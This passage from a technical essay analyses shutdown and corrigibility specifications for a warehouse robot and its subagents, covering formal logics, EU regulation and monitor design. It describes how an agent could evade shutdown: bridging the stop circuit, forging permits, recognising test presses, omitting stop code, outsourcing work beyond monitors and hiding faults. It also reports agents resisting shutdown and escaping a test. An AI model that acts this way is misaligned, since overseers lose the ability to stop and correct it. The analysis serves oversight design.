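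Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that no computer could run, but they leave open whether every practical learning method can be made safely interruptible. They mention policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly, as an uncertain case. Developers mostly train language-model agents with methods of this kind, so the result for Q-learning is little evidence that these agents can be made safely interruptible.

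Even a safely interruptible robot would need a shield. Since it behaves as if no interruption will come, it has no reason to stay below speed 3, or to leave the relay connected if disconnecting it saves time. Orseau and Armstrong note a similar gap for scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every day, which the agent should prepare for. They expect this to require a different solution.

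Adding a shield can also undo the indifference. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that learning still converges by treating the environment and the shield as one new environment, in which a press at speed 2 is an ordinary event after which the agent can only brake. Q-learning then finds the best behaviour with the interruptions included, so if people press more often in one aisle than in another, the agent learns to prefer the aisle with fewer presses. Orseau and Armstrong avoid this by changing the agent's behaviour during an interruption without changing its observations. Engineers who want both the deadline and the indifference would therefore need a shield that receives the press on a separate wire and keeps it out of the data the agent learns from.

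## Keeping the shutdown apparatus working

The shield stopped the agent from disconnecting the relay only because the shield's model allowed for a press of the shutdown button at any step. Engineers seldom have such a model for an agent that writes its own scripts, so they need a rule about the shutdown apparatus itself.

### An invariant on a sensor

The shortest rule lets the robot run only while the apparatus works:

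**G(¬halted → intact)**

The requirement to keep the shutdown apparatus working is a safety property, and violations of it can be detected early. If the agent cuts the wire at step 10 and keeps driving, the log up to step 10 is enough to prove the violation. The rules about halting are vacuously true until somebody presses the shutdown button, so checking only those rules would not reveal the cut before the first press.

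Taken literally, the rule is too strict. If the relay burns out while the robot is moving at speed 2, the robot violates the rule at that very step, and no agent could have avoided it. A workable version treats a fault as a stop signal:

**G(¬intact → F<sub>≤3</sub> (halted W restart))**

The robot can stop from top speed in three steps, so it can comply whenever a fault occurs. If the supervisor presses the button during those steps, losing the signal does no harm because the robot is already stopping.

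The European Union's Machinery Regulation contains almost the same rule in words, requiring protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command. Some autonomous mobile machines have a "supervisory function", a remote link through which a person receives information and can stop the machine. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

A broken brake is a special case because the rule then requires the robot to use the part that has failed. Engineers can work around this with brakes that a spring closes and electric power holds open, so a loss of power stops the wheels.

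The larger weakness is that the monitor observes the apparatus only through a sensor. A small current through the wire reveals a cut, but it doesn't reveal a relay stuck in the "run" position, because the relay only has to move when someone presses the button. Some safety devices therefore switch their own outputs off too briefly for the machine to react and check that the change appears on the line, though this doesn't test the brakes.

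A sensor also gives the agent a second way to comply. If the agent can reach the wiring, it can bridge the loop so that current still flows but the button is no longer part of the circuit. The log then shows "intact" at every step. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and to collect evidence of any intervention in their software, legitimate or not. This evidence helps if the agent cannot edit it. But where the Regulation mentions malicious attempts on a control system, it means attempts by third parties, which does not include a control program tampering with its own machine.

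### A duty to repair or report

The third item on the 2015 list, to repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage, asks for something milder than a halt. As a formula:

**G(¬intact → F<sub>≤m</sub> (intact ∨ reported))**

Within m steps of any fault, the apparatus must be working again or the supervisor must have a report. The robot may keep carrying pallets while it waits for a technician. The deadline makes the requirement a safety property too. The Machinery Regulation has a narrow counterpart, which requires that the failure of warning and signalling devices be apparent to the operator where those devices are essential for safety.

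Translating "repair, or at least notify" as a disjunction (∨) loses the preference for repair. An agent that could close the relay in a second can satisfy the formula by writing a report instead. Requiring both actions with separate deadlines, for example a report within two steps and a repair within a hundred, is closer to the original, as long as the agent is able to make the repair.

With m = 10, the agent can also exploit a loophole in the rule by repeatedly opening the relay for ten steps and closing it for one. Every step with an open relay has a step with a closed one at most ten steps later, so the log satisfies the rule, but a press at a random moment still has a ten in eleven chance of being lost. More simply, the agent can cut the wire and report the cut. The duty to repair therefore needs a companion rule that forbids the agent from causing the fault, and this rule needs a list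 of the actions that count as causing it. It is easy to list opening the relay, but harder to list actions like driving a heavy pallet over the cable.

"Reported" also needs a definition. A line in a file that nobody opens for days probably shouldn't count. But if only an acknowledgement from the supervisor counts, the agent cannot comply while she is asleep.

The rule also works only for faults that the agent or a sensor can observe. If "intact" means the true state of the relay, an agent can violate the rule because of a stuck contact it had no way of noticing. If it means the sensor's reading, the agent can satisfy the rule by interfering with the sensor. Letting the sensor alert the supervisor directly can reduce the problem, since the agent is then responsible only for the repair.

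Soares and colleagues describe how an agent can put too little or too much effort into keeping its shutdown apparatus working. In one of their designs, a correction term keeps the agent's expected utility the same whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. They prove that such an agent won't give up any expected utility, however little, to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose repairing worn brakes lowers the value of an uninterrupted shift from 10 to 9.99, while leaving them worn would lose 1,000 if someone pressed the button. The agent leaves them worn because the correction term compensates it for that loss.

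At the other extreme, an agent told to preserve shutdown "at all costs" might use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A formula causes the same problem if a planner must satisfy it with certainty and the sensor is imperfect, because another check always removes a little more doubt. Requiring only that the risk stay below a threshold avoids this, but the formula doesn't determine what the threshold should be.

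### The supervisor's ability to halt the robot

All these rules concern the condition of wires and relays, which matter only because the supervisor needs to be able to stop the robot. A *branching-time* logic can express what is possible as well as what happens. Its formulas describe the tree of all possible futures, with A for "on every path" and E for "on some path". *A Survey on Temporal Logics* (2010) gives the two basic patterns: a fact that holds at all states of every path is a safety property, and one that holds at some state of some path is a "possibility property". Combining the two gives

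**AG EF halted**

Suppose the formula requires that, from every state the robot can reach, there is some future in which it halts. This is too weak because it doesn't specify who brings the halt about. A robot that has cut the supervisor's wire still satisfies the formula if it could halt, even if it never will. So does a robot whose battery can run flat.

Alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in the 1990s, adds the missing name. The formula ⟨⟨human⟩⟩φ means that the human has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everybody else does. With a deadline, the requirement becomes

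**AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ F<sub>≤m</sub> halted**

The models for this logic are games called concurrent game structures, in which each player picks a move at every step and the moves together determine the next state. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) describes how to turn an ordinary diagram of states and transitions into such a game for a given agent.

The diagram alone doesn't show who controls the transitions. Two warehouses can have the same diagram, in which a running robot either keeps running or halts. In the first, the supervisor decides which by using a button, while in the second, the agent decides and the button is disconnected. AG EF halted is true in both, but the formula with ⟨⟨human⟩⟩ is true only in the first.

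Even the stronger formula can be true when the supervisor can't reliably stop the robot. Suppose there are two stop buttons at opposite ends of the building, and at any time the agent has disabled one of them. In each state, pressing the other button would stop the robot, so a winning strategy exists. But the supervisor doesn't know which button works and can reach only one before the deadline. The usual version of the logic lets a strategy depend on the full state of the game, including facts the player cannot see. A requirement for a real warehouse has to demand a strategy that the supervisor can follow with the information she has, such as "press the nearest button".

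### Why no formula about single runs captures the ability

An LTL monitor checks trace properties, which a system satisfies if all its runs do. Therefore, no trace property is equivalent to the supervisor's ability.

Suppose a robot has two states, running and halted. While running, it can keep running or halt because the supervisor presses the button. Once halted, it stays halted. Its set of traces T contains every trace in which it runs for a while and then halts forever, and the trace in which it runs forever, because the supervisor may never press the button.

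1. Suppose some trace property P expressed the ability exactly. A system would then satisfy P if and only if the supervisor could halt it from every running state.
2. In the robot just described she can, so T ⊆ P.
3. Delete the move from "running" to "halted". The new robot has a single trace, in which it runs forever. That trace was already in T, so the new set T′ is a subset of T.
4. Then T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P, and the new robot satisfies P. But nobody can halt it, which contradicts the first step.

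The argument applies to any trace property, with or without deadlines. Adding a sensor doesn't avoid the problem. If the original robot's log reads "intact" at every step, so does the one remaining trace, but that reading is now wrong.

The shield's rule, G(press → F<sub>≤2</sub> halted), is a trace property, but the shield still protected the relay because the model let the environment press at any step. The formula itself doesn't express the supervisor's ability to press at any step.

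Someone who knows every trace a system could produce may still be unable to tell whether its supervisor can halt it. *Graded Monads and Graded Logics for the Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum* (2018) gives a formula about possible moves that is true of one system and false of another with the same traces. For the robot, add a third state called "stuck", which it can enter at any time. This state looks like "running" in the log, but no transition leads from it to "halted", so the supervisor can no longer stop the robot. The set of traces doesn't change, because it already included "running forever". If the log records only whether the robot has halted, the ability to halt it is therefore not even a hyperproperty, since a hyperproperty depends only on the set of traces.

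Checking the ability therefore requires a model of the system. With a model, the check takes little computation. *A Survey on Temporal Logics* reports that the time needed for CTL, a common branching-time logic, grows linearly with the size of the model and the formula, while for LTL it is exponential. Engineers can also compute the set of states from which the supervisor can stop the robot in time, and define "intact" as "the robot is in one of these states". The invariant from the beginning of this section then protects the ability after all, provided that the model is right and the sensors show which state the robot is in.

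### Permission that has to keep arriving

The fourth encoding changes the hardware. Instead of sending a signal to stop the robot, the supervisor's console keeps sending permission to run, and she stops the robot by withholding it:

**G(¬permit → X halted)**

A robot with these brakes can comply only at speed 0 or 1, as with the earlier rule about halting at the next step, so F<sub>≤3</sub> halted is the practical version. Both versions are safety properties, and a monitor with its own control of the brakes can enforce them.

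Cutting the channel now causes a halt, because the new rule requires the robot to stop when it receives no signal. The old rule put no limits on the robot in that case. Opening the relay used to help a planner drive at speed 3, but now it would halt the robot for the rest of its shift. The change also lets the shield handle accidental relay failures. Under the old rule, if the relay could break by itself at any moment, the shield could not guarantee a timely stop from any running state. Now a broken relay has the same effect as withheld permission, so the shield only has to keep the robot slow enough to stop in time.

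The Machinery Regulation requires this arrangement for remote-controlled mobile machines, which must stop automatically and immediately if they detect no validation signal within a specified time. Railways have long used a similar device in case the driver loses consciousness.

The weak point is now a permit that the supervisor didn't send. If permits always arrive, the system satisfies the formula whatever the robot does, even if nobody can turn the permits off. An agent that can produce its own permits never has to stop. The obvious defence is for the console to timestamp each permit and sign it with a key the agent doesn't have, so that the agent can't forge permits or replay old ones. A device outside the agent has to check the signature and control the brakes.

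Signatures don't help if the console sends a valid permit that no human intended. If a program sends a permit every second until somebody clicks "stop", the permits show only that the program is running, and they may continue after the screen has frozen. Railways had a similar problem with the driver's pedal, which a heavy bag could hold down. Many European trains therefore make an emergency stop unless the driver briefly releases the pedal after holding it for 30 seconds. The warehouse could also ask the supervisor to confirm every 30 seconds, but then she could hardly look after ten robots at once. Allowing her to issue longer permits would save effort, but the agent could then ask her for one that lasts until Monday.

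The other drawback is false alarms. Suppose the console sends a permit every second over radio, and one in 10,000 fails to arrive. If the robot stops whenever a permit is missing, it makes about three unnecessary stops per eight-hour shift (28,800 seconds). If it stops only after three permits in a row are missing, and losses are independent, an unnecessary stop happens about once in 35 million shifts, but the robot reacts two seconds more slowly. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when the robot drives behind steel shelving, so unnecessary stops would be much more frequent than that.

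Anyone with a radio jammer could also halt the whole warehouse. That is tolerable when the machines are moving pallets, and the Machinery Regulation already requires that a failed wireless connection not create a hazard. This encoding is a poor choice for an aircraft in flight or any other system that is dangerous when it stops.

The table compares the three trace formulas on four runs. In every run, the robot keeps driving and nobody presses the button or withholds permission. The "wire" carries the stop signal for the first two formulas and the permits for the last.

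| Run | Invariant | Repair or report | Permission | Could the supervisor halt the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cuts the wire and says nothing | violated | violated after m steps | violated | no |
| The agent cuts the wire and keeps reporting it | violated | satisfied | violated | no |
| The agent cuts the wire and feeds in a false signal | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | no |
| The wire works | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | yes |

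In the last two runs the logs can be identical, as the subset proof would lead one to expect.

### Test presses

The supervisor can get evidence missing from the log by pressing the button as a test. If the robot keeps driving, she knows that the press could not stop it at that moment. If it halts, she knows only that the apparatus worked then; the agent may still cut the wire an hour later.

A rule can make such tests compulsory, for example by requiring at least one press per shift and a timely halt after each press. This is a trace property, and it rules out the robot that nobody can halt, because that robot fails the first test. However, each test interrupts the robot's work, and faults can go undetected between tests. With one test at the end of each shift, a fault that occurs at a random moment stays hidden for half a shift on average.

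If faults occur at random and 300 independent test presses of the shutdown button all succeed, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that chooses when to disconnect the relay is harder to catch. If tests take place at eight every morning, it can reconnect the relay at 7:59. If the tests are unannounced and randomly timed, an agent that keeps the relay disconnected a tenth of the time has only about a 4% chance of passing 30 of them.

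Testing the shutdown button at random times doesn't help if the agent can recognise a test during or just before it. The agent may read the technician's calendar, or learn that test presses come when the aisles are empty while real ones follow an accident. It can then cooperate in every test and resist the first real press, and the supervisor could learn nothing about that press from a perfect test record. In published tests, some language-model agents have interfered with their own shutdown. Thorstad objects that the most comprehensive study covered a single task without significant harm, and that the problem lay largely with one of the thirteen models.

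The supervisor can make tests harder to recognise by using the same button, people and procedure as for a real stop, and by counting every real stop as a test. The aftermath will often still differ, because she restarts the robot after a test but may retrain or replace the agent after a real stop. This matters less if the agent cannot foresee which will follow. The very short test pulses on a safety line are easier to recognise, because anything that can measure their length can tell them from a button press.

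Three hundred successful presses are good evidence about the relay and the spring-loaded brakes, because neither can recognise a test. The presses are much weaker evidence about an agent that might want to avoid shutdown, since it could recognise a test and comply only then. This is another reason to have a simple device outside the agent do the stopping, because the supervisor can then test everything the halt depends on.

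### Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a specification

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply systems it classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can intervene in their operation or interrupt them. The means can be a stop button or something comparable, as long as it lets the system halt "in a safe state".

"Enabled" and "allows" describe an ability. In the notation used here, the clause is roughly

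**AG ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩ F (halted ∧ safe)**

The "always" comes from the article's first paragraph, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use. The subset proof shows that logs in which nobody pressed the button cannot establish compliance, however many there are, so a provider has to show it from the design or from tests.

The clause sets no deadline, so the F in the formula has no bound, although a stop that took a week would hardly count as effective oversight. The clause also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", a qualifier that has no counterpart in logic. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) adds in *The Law of Stop* that the Act rarely gives enough detail to determine who may stop the system and when, what counts as a safe state, or how to handle a system that resists.

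The formula also holds when people are able to stop a machine but don't. Perez describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, in which an escalator caught a fallen man's clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button before an employee stopped the machine. He died ten days later.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline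 for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

The warehouse robot will probably never fall under Article 14 directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I that is exempt from most of the Act, and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that take effect by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory earlier, on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from a maker of safety equipment. Its emergency-stop clause is stricter than Article 14. The stop function must be available and operational at all times, whatever mode the machine is in, and the device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks.

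Binding stop requirements are rare outside machinery regulation. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found such requirements in seven. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he analyzed involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible but absent, cases involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity to stop the system. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain that capacity at each point where someone can halt an agentic system. Cutting a stop button's wire could then count as a breach from the day it was cut, even if nobody ever needed the button.

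## Passing shutdown on to subagents

A stop button halts only the programs it can reach. If an agent has written control software for a crane, the crane may keep lifting after the supervisor stops the agent. The last item on the 2015 list covers this case by letting an agent create subagents only if they are corrigible too. A subagent is any program, copy or successor that an agent starts or builds and that can act after the agent has stopped.

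### Why an indifferent agent leaves out the stop code

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent starting a construction project. It will write new software to control all the heavy machinery, and it could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. This would take at least a little extra time and computing power. By their Theorem 6, an agent made indifferent to the button won't spend even the smallest amount of either on this, for the same reason that it left its worn brakes unrepaired.

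Each way of writing the software has two values. v<sub>N</sub> is the utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and v<sub>S</sub> is the result's rating under a separate shutdown function if somebody does. Suppose that software without stop code has v<sub>N</sub> = 100 and, because the machines would keep running after a press, v<sub>S</sub> = −1,000. With stop code, v<sub>N</sub> = 99.9 and v<sub>S</sub> = 0.

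1. After a press, the agent receives v<sub>S</sub> plus the correction term f, which the designers set to v<sub>N</sub> − v<sub>S</sub> for each action.
2. Without stop code, f = 100 + 1,000 = 1,100. After a press the agent expects −1,000 + 1,100 = 100.
3. With stop code, f = 99.9 − 0 = 99.9. After a press the agent expects 99.9.
4. The agent therefore expects 100 without stop code and 99.9 with it, whether or not anybody presses. It leaves the stop code out.

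The rating v<sub>S</sub> always cancels, so a punishment of a million would change nothing.

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their desiderata. The fifth asks the agent to maximize U<sub>N</sub> unless somebody presses the button, and an exact U<sub>N</sub>-maximizer prefers 100 to 99.9. The fourth asks it to pass shutdown on, which may lower U<sub>N</sub> by 0.1. Soares and colleagues leave open how much time and effort an agent should spend on passing shutdown on. A version of indifference by Stuart Armstrong avoids the failure, but an agent built that way acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

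### A formula for helpers that don't exist yet

A rule about recorded events can require the machines to halt, regardless of how much the agent values their halting. To cover one helper program, such as the warehouse robot's route planner, the halting rule needs one more basic fact, halted<sub>planner</sub>, as in G(arrive → F<sub>≤k</sub> halted<sub>planner</sub>). Each additional helper needs its own fact. But an LTL formula has a fixed, finite list of facts, and the agent may start any number of helpers that the engineers didn't anticipate when they wrote it.

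First-order temporal logic adds variables for individual things:

**G ∀x : start(x). G(arrive → F<sub>≤k</sub> halted(x))**

If the agent starts a program x, then each time the shutdown signal arrives from that step on, x must be halted within k steps.

A shortcut in plain LTL is to define a single fact, "all helpers halted", and write G(arrive → F<sub>≤k</sub> all_halted). This is good enough for a simple stop, although the program that computes the fact must then keep track of the helpers. The shortcut fails when a rule has to match two events from the same helper, such as a rule that every helper must report its identity within two steps of starting. If the log records only "some helper started" and "some helper reported", a second report from one helper can be counted as the missing report from another.

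*From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) defines a logic of this kind, developed for checking Android apps. Each step of the log is a set of actions such as sms(1234), and "for every x" ranges only over the values that appear in the log at that step, so the monitor never has to try every possible value. As a result, the logic can't express certain rules about things the log doesn't mention, such as a rule for all phone numbers outside the user's contact list. Similarly, a formula about every subagent doesn't cover one that starts without leaving a log entry.

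The formula needs two repairs. One is to cover subagents that other subagents start. The recorder can keep a list that begins with the agent and adds each program that a listed program starts. If start(x) means that any program on the list starts x, the formula covers subagents at every level.

The second repair concerns timing. If the signal arrives at step 5 and the agent starts a helper at step 6, while it is still braking, the inner rule for that helper begins at step 6 and misses the arrival. A separate rule has to close the gap:

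**G(arrive → X (nostart W restart))**

Here nostart means that no member of the family starts anything. This rule can be written in plain LTL because it forbids all starts without distinguishing between helpers.

### One monitor for each helper

A monitor can check the first-order formula by treating each helper as a separate case. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (Roşu and Chen, 2011) shows how to do this for properties of any kind. One of its examples concerns iterators, the objects a Java program uses to step through a collection of data. A program should check whether an iterator has any elements left before requesting the next one. The engineer writes this rule as if only one iterator existed, then marks it as applying to each. The monitor splits the log into one slice per iterator and runs a copy of the ordinary monitor on each slice.

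Some events belong to several slices. For example, when a program changes a collection, that event goes to the slice of every iterator over the collection. Likewise, a stop signal applies to all the subagents, so one signal starts the countdown in every copy of the monitor.

Each copy can be the four-state machine that counts down from "two left" to "violated". The monitor creates one in the state *idle* when the log shows start(planner), and another when it shows start(door). Every slice must also include the clock ticks, because a slice leaves out the other helpers' events, and a deadline counted in the remaining entries would give a helper more time whenever the others were busy.

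Bauer, Küster and Vegliach similarly use an automaton that spawns further automata as it reads a log. They prove that no monitor can be complete for their whole logic, because no algorithm can decide for every first-order formula whether a log already rules it out. Their construction is sound, so its verdicts are correct, but it may miss some. The helper rule avoids this problem because each copy is a finite machine, and a run has violated the rule exactly when one of the copies has reached *violated*.

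The monitor may still have to keep too many copies. Bauer and colleagues show that for some formulas, any monitor must grow with the log. The helper rule needs a copy for every helper that can still act, so an agent that starts a million helpers forces the monitor to keep a million copies. Limiting the number of live helpers prevents this. With a limit of ten, the engineers could even return to plain LTL by assigning helpers to numbered slots, since ten "halted" facts would cover every helper that can exist at one time.

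### Watching the family or restricting its growth

The simplest policy is to let the agent start subagents without restriction, monitor the whole group, and stop every member when the shutdown signal arrives. On a single computer, the operating system can do much of this by running the group in a container, a closed environment whose processes it can end together. The monitor should block new starts before it ends anything. Otherwise, while it works through a list of running programs, one it hasn't ended yet may start another that isn't on the list.

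Watching works only if the monitor sees every start and can reach every program when the time comes. The alternative is to restrict creation, so that nothing starts unless it is registered under the same monitor:

**G ∀x : start(x). registered(x)**

This helps only if "registered" means that the monitor can identify x, end x, and intercept any attempt by x to start another program. The monitor then covers later generations too, because the agent is registered at the beginning and every start command from a registered program passes through the monitor, which either registers the new program or blocks the command.

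The creation rule is a safety property. If a trace violates it, some x starts without registration at some step i. Later events can't change that, so no continuation of the finite log up to step i satisfies the rule. A monitor can also enforce the rule, because it can block a start command, whereas it can't block a clock tick.

The halting rule for subagents is also a safety property, but it can't expose an unstoppable subagent until somebody presses the button. The creation rule detects such a subagent when it starts. It also means the monitor doesn't have to determine from the subagent's code whether it would obey a stop signal, which no general method can do for every program.

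But the rule forbids a lot of useful work. A freight company won't register its booking system with the warehouse's monitor, so the agent can't use it to order a truck. Even a web search starts a process on another computer, so a literal reading of the rule would forbid most uses of the internet. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) makes the related point that any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can create or control new actuators without limit. The rule also forbids a coding agent from producing software that customers run on their own machines. And some programs, such as one that watches the fire sensors, should keep running after the agent stops. The engineers can register such a program as exempt from the stop signal, but then they must make sure it does nothing except watch the sensors.

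The loss of utility from registration can also lead an agent to move work outside the rule's scope. Suppose the indifferent agent from Theorem 6 loses 0.1 units of utility by registering a helper, but only 0.05 by giving the same task to an outside service. If requests to services aren't logged as starts, the agent will outsource the task, even if it has no preference for avoiding shutdown.

### Two helpers, a midnight job and a freight booking

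Suppose the limit is two steps and the signal arrives at step 5, when the robot is at speed 2. The agent started a route planner at step 1 and a program that operates the loading door at step 2. At step 3 it scheduled a stock count to run on the warehouse server at midnight, and at step 4 it asked the freight company's service to book trucks for the week.

| Program | After the signal | First-order halting formula |
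|---|---|---|
| The agent | brakes and halts at step 7 | not covered, because the log has no start event for the agent; the original halting rule covers it |
| Route planner | halts at step 6 | satisfied |
| Door program | still running at step 7 | violated at step 7 |
| Midnight stock count | starts at midnight | satisfied, because no signal arrives after it starts |
| Freight booking | continues to book trucks | not covered, because the log has no start event |

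The stock count satisfies the first-order formula but breaks the rule against new starts after a signal, provided that the server reports the start and names the agent as the source. That violation appears only at midnight, when the supervisor may have gone home. Counting the act of scheduling as the start is better, because the job then joins the family at step 3. The definition of "halted" then has to change too, because a job waiting in a queue does nothing and would count as halted all afternoon under the usual definition. For scheduled work, "halted" should mean that the job has left the queue for good.

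Perez describes the same problem in law. A halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them. Stopping an agentic system at one site may leave it active at another.

The freight booking is harder. If a request to the service counts as a start, the formula requires proof within two steps that the booking work has halted. If the service never reports back, every stop would violate the formula. If it confirms cancellations, the confirmation can serve as the "halted" event, though another company's computer may need more than two steps to send it. If it doesn't, the supervisor can still revoke the password or digital key the agent used to place orders, one of the ordinary measures that Perez recommends because they work whatever the model does. This might prevent further bookings in the warehouse's name. A truck already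 on the road will still arrive, and the formula doesn't require anyone to recall it.

Work that agents do on other people's computers also loses its link to the family. Perez recounts how, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A monitor that sorts events by identity works only if somebody attaches the right identity to each event, which the victim of an intrusion usually can't do.

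A single deadline for every helper may also be unsafe. If one helper watches the aisle for people, it should keep running until the wheels stand still. Perez compares such cases to a chemical plant, which operators have to bring down in a fixed order because an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. LTL can express an order among helpers that the engineers know in advance:

**G(arrive → (watching W standing))**

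Here "watching" means that the helper is working, and "standing" means that the wheels have stopped. The watcher's deadline therefore has to be later than the robot's.

### When the helpers run on different computers

So far, a single log has recorded all events in order. If the planner runs on another server, somebody has to merge two logs, and the servers' clocks may not match. Suppose the supervisor presses the button at 10:00:00 and the planner starts a new helper one second later. If the planner's clock is two seconds slow, the merged log shows the start at 9:59:59, before the press.

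Distributed systems therefore often use *causal order*. One event comes before another if the same program did both in that order, or if a chain of messages leads from the first to the second. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) builds a logic on this order. Each program evaluates formulas using the information that has reached it so far, and @A(φ) means that φ held at the latest event of program A about which the current program has received information, directly or through other programs.

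Every program keeps a count of the events it has recorded for each of the others. It attaches this list of counts, called a vector clock, to each message, along with its latest information about each program. The receiver adopts any information newer than its own. Suppose the console releases the robot and then stops it again, but the stop message arrives first. A planner that acted on the last message to arrive would resume work. With vector clocks, the stop message carries a higher count of console events, so the planner doesn't replace it with the late release.

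The planner could check the following condition before it starts a helper:

**@Console(status = run)**

In Bollig's logic, this formula is false if the planner has never received information from the console, so the planner starts nothing. The similar-looking ¬@Console(status = stop) is true in that case, so the planner can go ahead.

Causal order doesn't determine whether a system has met its obligations to the supervisor. In Bollig's main example, one program tests a software change and another decides whether to adopt it. The tests first pass and then fail, but the failure report is still in transit when the second program decides. A monitor that sorts events by sending time would block the change, but Bollig's monitor allows it because the second program couldn't have known about the failure. Shutdown has the same gap between *press*, when the supervisor sends the stop message, and *arrive*,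 when the planner receives it. A planner that starts a helper during that gap has obeyed every signal it received, but the supervisor has one more program to stop. If the message never arrives, the planner can go on starting helpers indefinitely, because the latest status it has received from the console is still "run".

A better way to stop a distributed group of agents is to require each subagent to keep renewing its permission to run. If every subagent stops once its permit is more than a few seconds old, a lost stop message does no harm. The clocks don't have to agree on the time of day, but each must measure a few seconds correctly, and the subagent must be able to reject a delayed permit. The midnight job can follow the same rule by asking for a permit before it runs.

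Bollig's logic also assumes a fixed, finite set of programs, so it doesn't cover helpers that the agent creates during the run unless the engineers set aside slots for them. Adding programs also makes messages larger: in one test with sixteen conditions, the monitoring data in each message grew from 1.1 kilobytes with two programs to 17 with thirty-two. Bollig also asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write two small workflows with such conditions, three times each. In one run, Codex misplaced an operator, so the formula checked the wrong program's history. Codex's own tests exposed the mistake, and all six final workflows gave the expected results.

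### A child that somebody can stop and a child that is corrigible

Even if the monitor ends every helper on time, the family may not meet the 2015 requirement that new agents themselves be corrigible. Suppose the door program runs on a language model. It hides faults in the door's motor so that the supervisor has no reason to stop it, and it looks for a way off the monitor's list. When the signal arrives, the monitor ends it within one step. The log satisfies the halting formula and the creation rule, although the program was never corrigible. A corrigible helper can also miss a deadline counted from the press because the signal reaches it late, as with the stuck relay.

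The difference matters most when the monitor fails, because then the helper will stop only if it is disposed to. It also matters before a helper is stopped, since the helper can interfere with the shutdown of others. Researchers reported in 2026 that language models sometimes act to protect other models from shutdown. The monitor should therefore send the signal to each helper directly rather than rely on helpers to pass it on.

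Two later designs aim at the agent's incentives instead. Holtman describes a safety layer, claims that it meets all five of the 2015 desiderata, including the one on subagents, and proves that it works in a large class of "non-hostile" simulated worlds. In this model, an action is a set of commands to any machines or remotely operated subagents that exist at the time. A subagent that acts only on the agent's commands is the easy case for a monitor, because it stops when the commands stop, unless it keeps carrying out the last one. Holtman also points to a later paper in which an agent provably meets all the desiderata but is still less corrigible than one would like.

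Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal *recursively corrigible* if it is corrigible and gives the agent a reason to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible too. The construction has three parts:

1. The agent can refuse, at no cost, any correction to itself or to the agents it creates. A helper that people can correct is then no less useful to it than one they can't.
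2. The agent's reward for each action is the value the action would have had if the agent had refused corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Accepting is therefore always the better choice.
3. The agent pays a penalty for creating an agent that isn't recursively corrigible, and the penalty is larger than anything it could gain by doing so.

This answers Theorem 6 in the construction example. There, the penalty for leaving out stop code applied only after the button was pressed, and the correction term cancelled it. Hudson's penalty applies when the agent creates the software, whether or not anybody later presses the button, so nothing cancels it and the agent gives up the 0.1. Hudson proves that the resulting goal loses no performance as long as nobody requests a correction. But the proof measures performance by a goal that already includes the penalty, so it doesn't count the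 0.1 as a loss. The conflict that Soares and colleagues found between their fourth and fifth desiderata remains, and Hudson resolves it in favour of passing shutdown on.

Hudson's experiments test only whether an agent accepts its own shutdown or correction, and the result about subagents assumes that the set of actions that create incorrigible agents is known. Soares and colleagues rejected penalties for building agents without shutdown buttons in 2015, because an agent that still gains from the forbidden result will look for ways to get it that the definition doesn't cover. Hudson's free refusals remove part of that gain, but the set still has to be defined correctly. For the near future, Hudson suggests approximating it as the actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. In the warehouse, this approximation would miss both the midnight job and a door program that runs an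 existing language model with new instructions.

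## Not steering whether the button is pressed

The door program that hid faults in its motor kept the supervisor satisfied, so she never sent a stop signal. It didn't have to disobey a signal or damage a wire. An agent steers whether the button is pressed when it makes a press more or less likely by any means other than doing its task well or badly where the supervisor can see. None of the rules about halting, the shutdown apparatus or helper programs cover how the supervisor reaches her decision, so an agent can satisfy them all while controlling what she believes.

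### Why an agent might steer

In the earlier example of an agent that finds a fault in itself, the agent hides the fault if shutting down is worth less than 7.75 to it. Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues gives this threshold for any action that costs the agent something and lowers the chance of a press:

**threshold = v − qχ/δ**

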